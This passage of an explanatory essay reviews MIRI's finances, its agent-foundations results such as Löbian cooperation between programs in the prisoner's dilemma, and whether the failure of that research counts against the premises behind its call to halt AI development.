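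MIRI's finances do not explain the decision either. Thanks to large gifts in 2020 and 2021, it held no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025, when MIRI (2025) described itself as having moved from technical research to raising the alarm. The following June, MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with the fundraiser, these roughly tripled its reserves. Soares still wants a halt. In an interview described in IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026), he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50 percent.

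### What the research produced

In its 2018 update, MIRI said it had contributed to today's understanding that AI accidents are an important risk, and to early statements of problems such as corrigibility (how to build a system that accepts correction). It also listed contributions to logical induction, to the decision theories that began with Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, and to reflective oracles, which are idealized devices for reasoning about agents that use the same device.

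One of the smaller results on the list shows what this research looks like when it succeeds. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each do better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it can prove, in a fixed theory T, that the other will cooperate. Two copies of the program might seem stuck, each waiting for the other. Let φ be the statement "both copies cooperate". If T proves φ, both copies will find the proof and cooperate, so φ is true. T can establish this by examining their code:

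$$T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves φ, and the copies cooperate. As long as T proves only true statements, a program that will defect can't exploit the copies, because T can't prove that it cooperates. Löb's theorem, which was an obstacle to an agent trusting its successor, makes cooperation possible here. The result is surprising, but it applies to idealized programs, and nobody has shown how to apply it to trained networks.

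Outsiders have credited MIRI mainly with describing the problem. Open Philanthropy's advisers generally agreed that the institute deserved some support for that alone, even though they doubted its solutions. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking for himself called the agent-foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He said a later ambitious research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had led to essentially nothing.

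When someone asked for a list of MIRI's recent outputs and what they had cost, the employee said that MIRI wants to remain free to try unusual projects without justifying each one in detail, and that donors who want a measurable product should give elsewhere. This is a reasonable way to run an organization that makes long bets, but outsiders can't tell how much time and money the failed work used, which they would need to know to estimate how much more it might take.

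### Whether failure counts against the concepts

The record counts against premise 5 at the scale and speed at which MIRI worked. MIRI was small, and before 2017 it planned to level off at 13 to 17 research staff, but lack of money doesn't seem to be what stopped it. Its leaders gave up the 2017 project in a year when they had raised over $6 million, and they parted with the agent-foundations team because they thought too little time remained. Their judgement carries weight because they had strong reasons to believe in the work. A larger field might go faster, though Soares thought in 2018 that some confusions can be cleared up only after others, and working in parallel can't speed up that kind of sequence much.

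This history barely affects premises 1 to 4, which MIRI's leaders still hold, because none of them implies that anyone will find better concepts soon. The position is consistent, but it means that no setback at MIRI could have weakened the institute's main warning. Progress would have shown that the research was worth funding, and the lack of progress became a reason to halt AI development. Evidence about these premises has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of whether rough concepts let people predict what capable systems will do.

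Critics also conclude that if able people search for a theory of agency for ten years and don't find one, the kind they want may not exist. Dewey came close to this view when he said that the lack of useful precedents probably reflected badly on the approach, and Soares himself allowed that the theory might be flawed.

How much the failure should change someone's mind depends on how likely they thought success was. Suppose a person gives even odds that a usable theory exists, and thinks that if it does, a group like MIRI's had a 10 percent chance of finding it in that time. After the failure, the probability that the theory exists falls only from 50 to 47 percent. If the person had instead put the group's chance at 50 percent, it falls to 33 percent. The failure is therefore a bigger problem for people who shared Soares's confidence in 2018 than for those who always thought the research was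 unlikely to succeed.

MIRI's results complicate the critics' argument because they show that vague questions about reasoning sometimes have exact answers. But most of those answers describe how an idealized agent should form beliefs and make choices. Far fewer of the results address what it means for a trained system to have one goal rather than another, which is the concept premise 3 depends on most.

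Another complaint is that the institute doesn't learn from its mistakes. One critic of the fundraiser quoted Clara Collier's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Asterisk* magazine. Collier points out that modern AI is completely different from the hand-built systems Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008, yet the core of MIRI's story hasn't changed. The employee replied that the type of AI was never central. He said Yudkowsky's view was that any system capable enough to end all wars or invent longevity technology would be very hard to align, and that one people grow instead of designing would be harder still. That is a fair defence of the warning, but it doesn't work as well for premise 5, because the 2017 project depended on developers adopting something other than gradient descent, and they did not.

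Premise 5 sets a deadline, which MIRI is now trying to postpone rather than meet. If governments agreed to halt development, a research programme too slow to finish by 2032 might still finish in time. But MIRI (2025) lists a communications team and a governance team in its description of its work towards a halt, so the theory would have to come from people working elsewhere.
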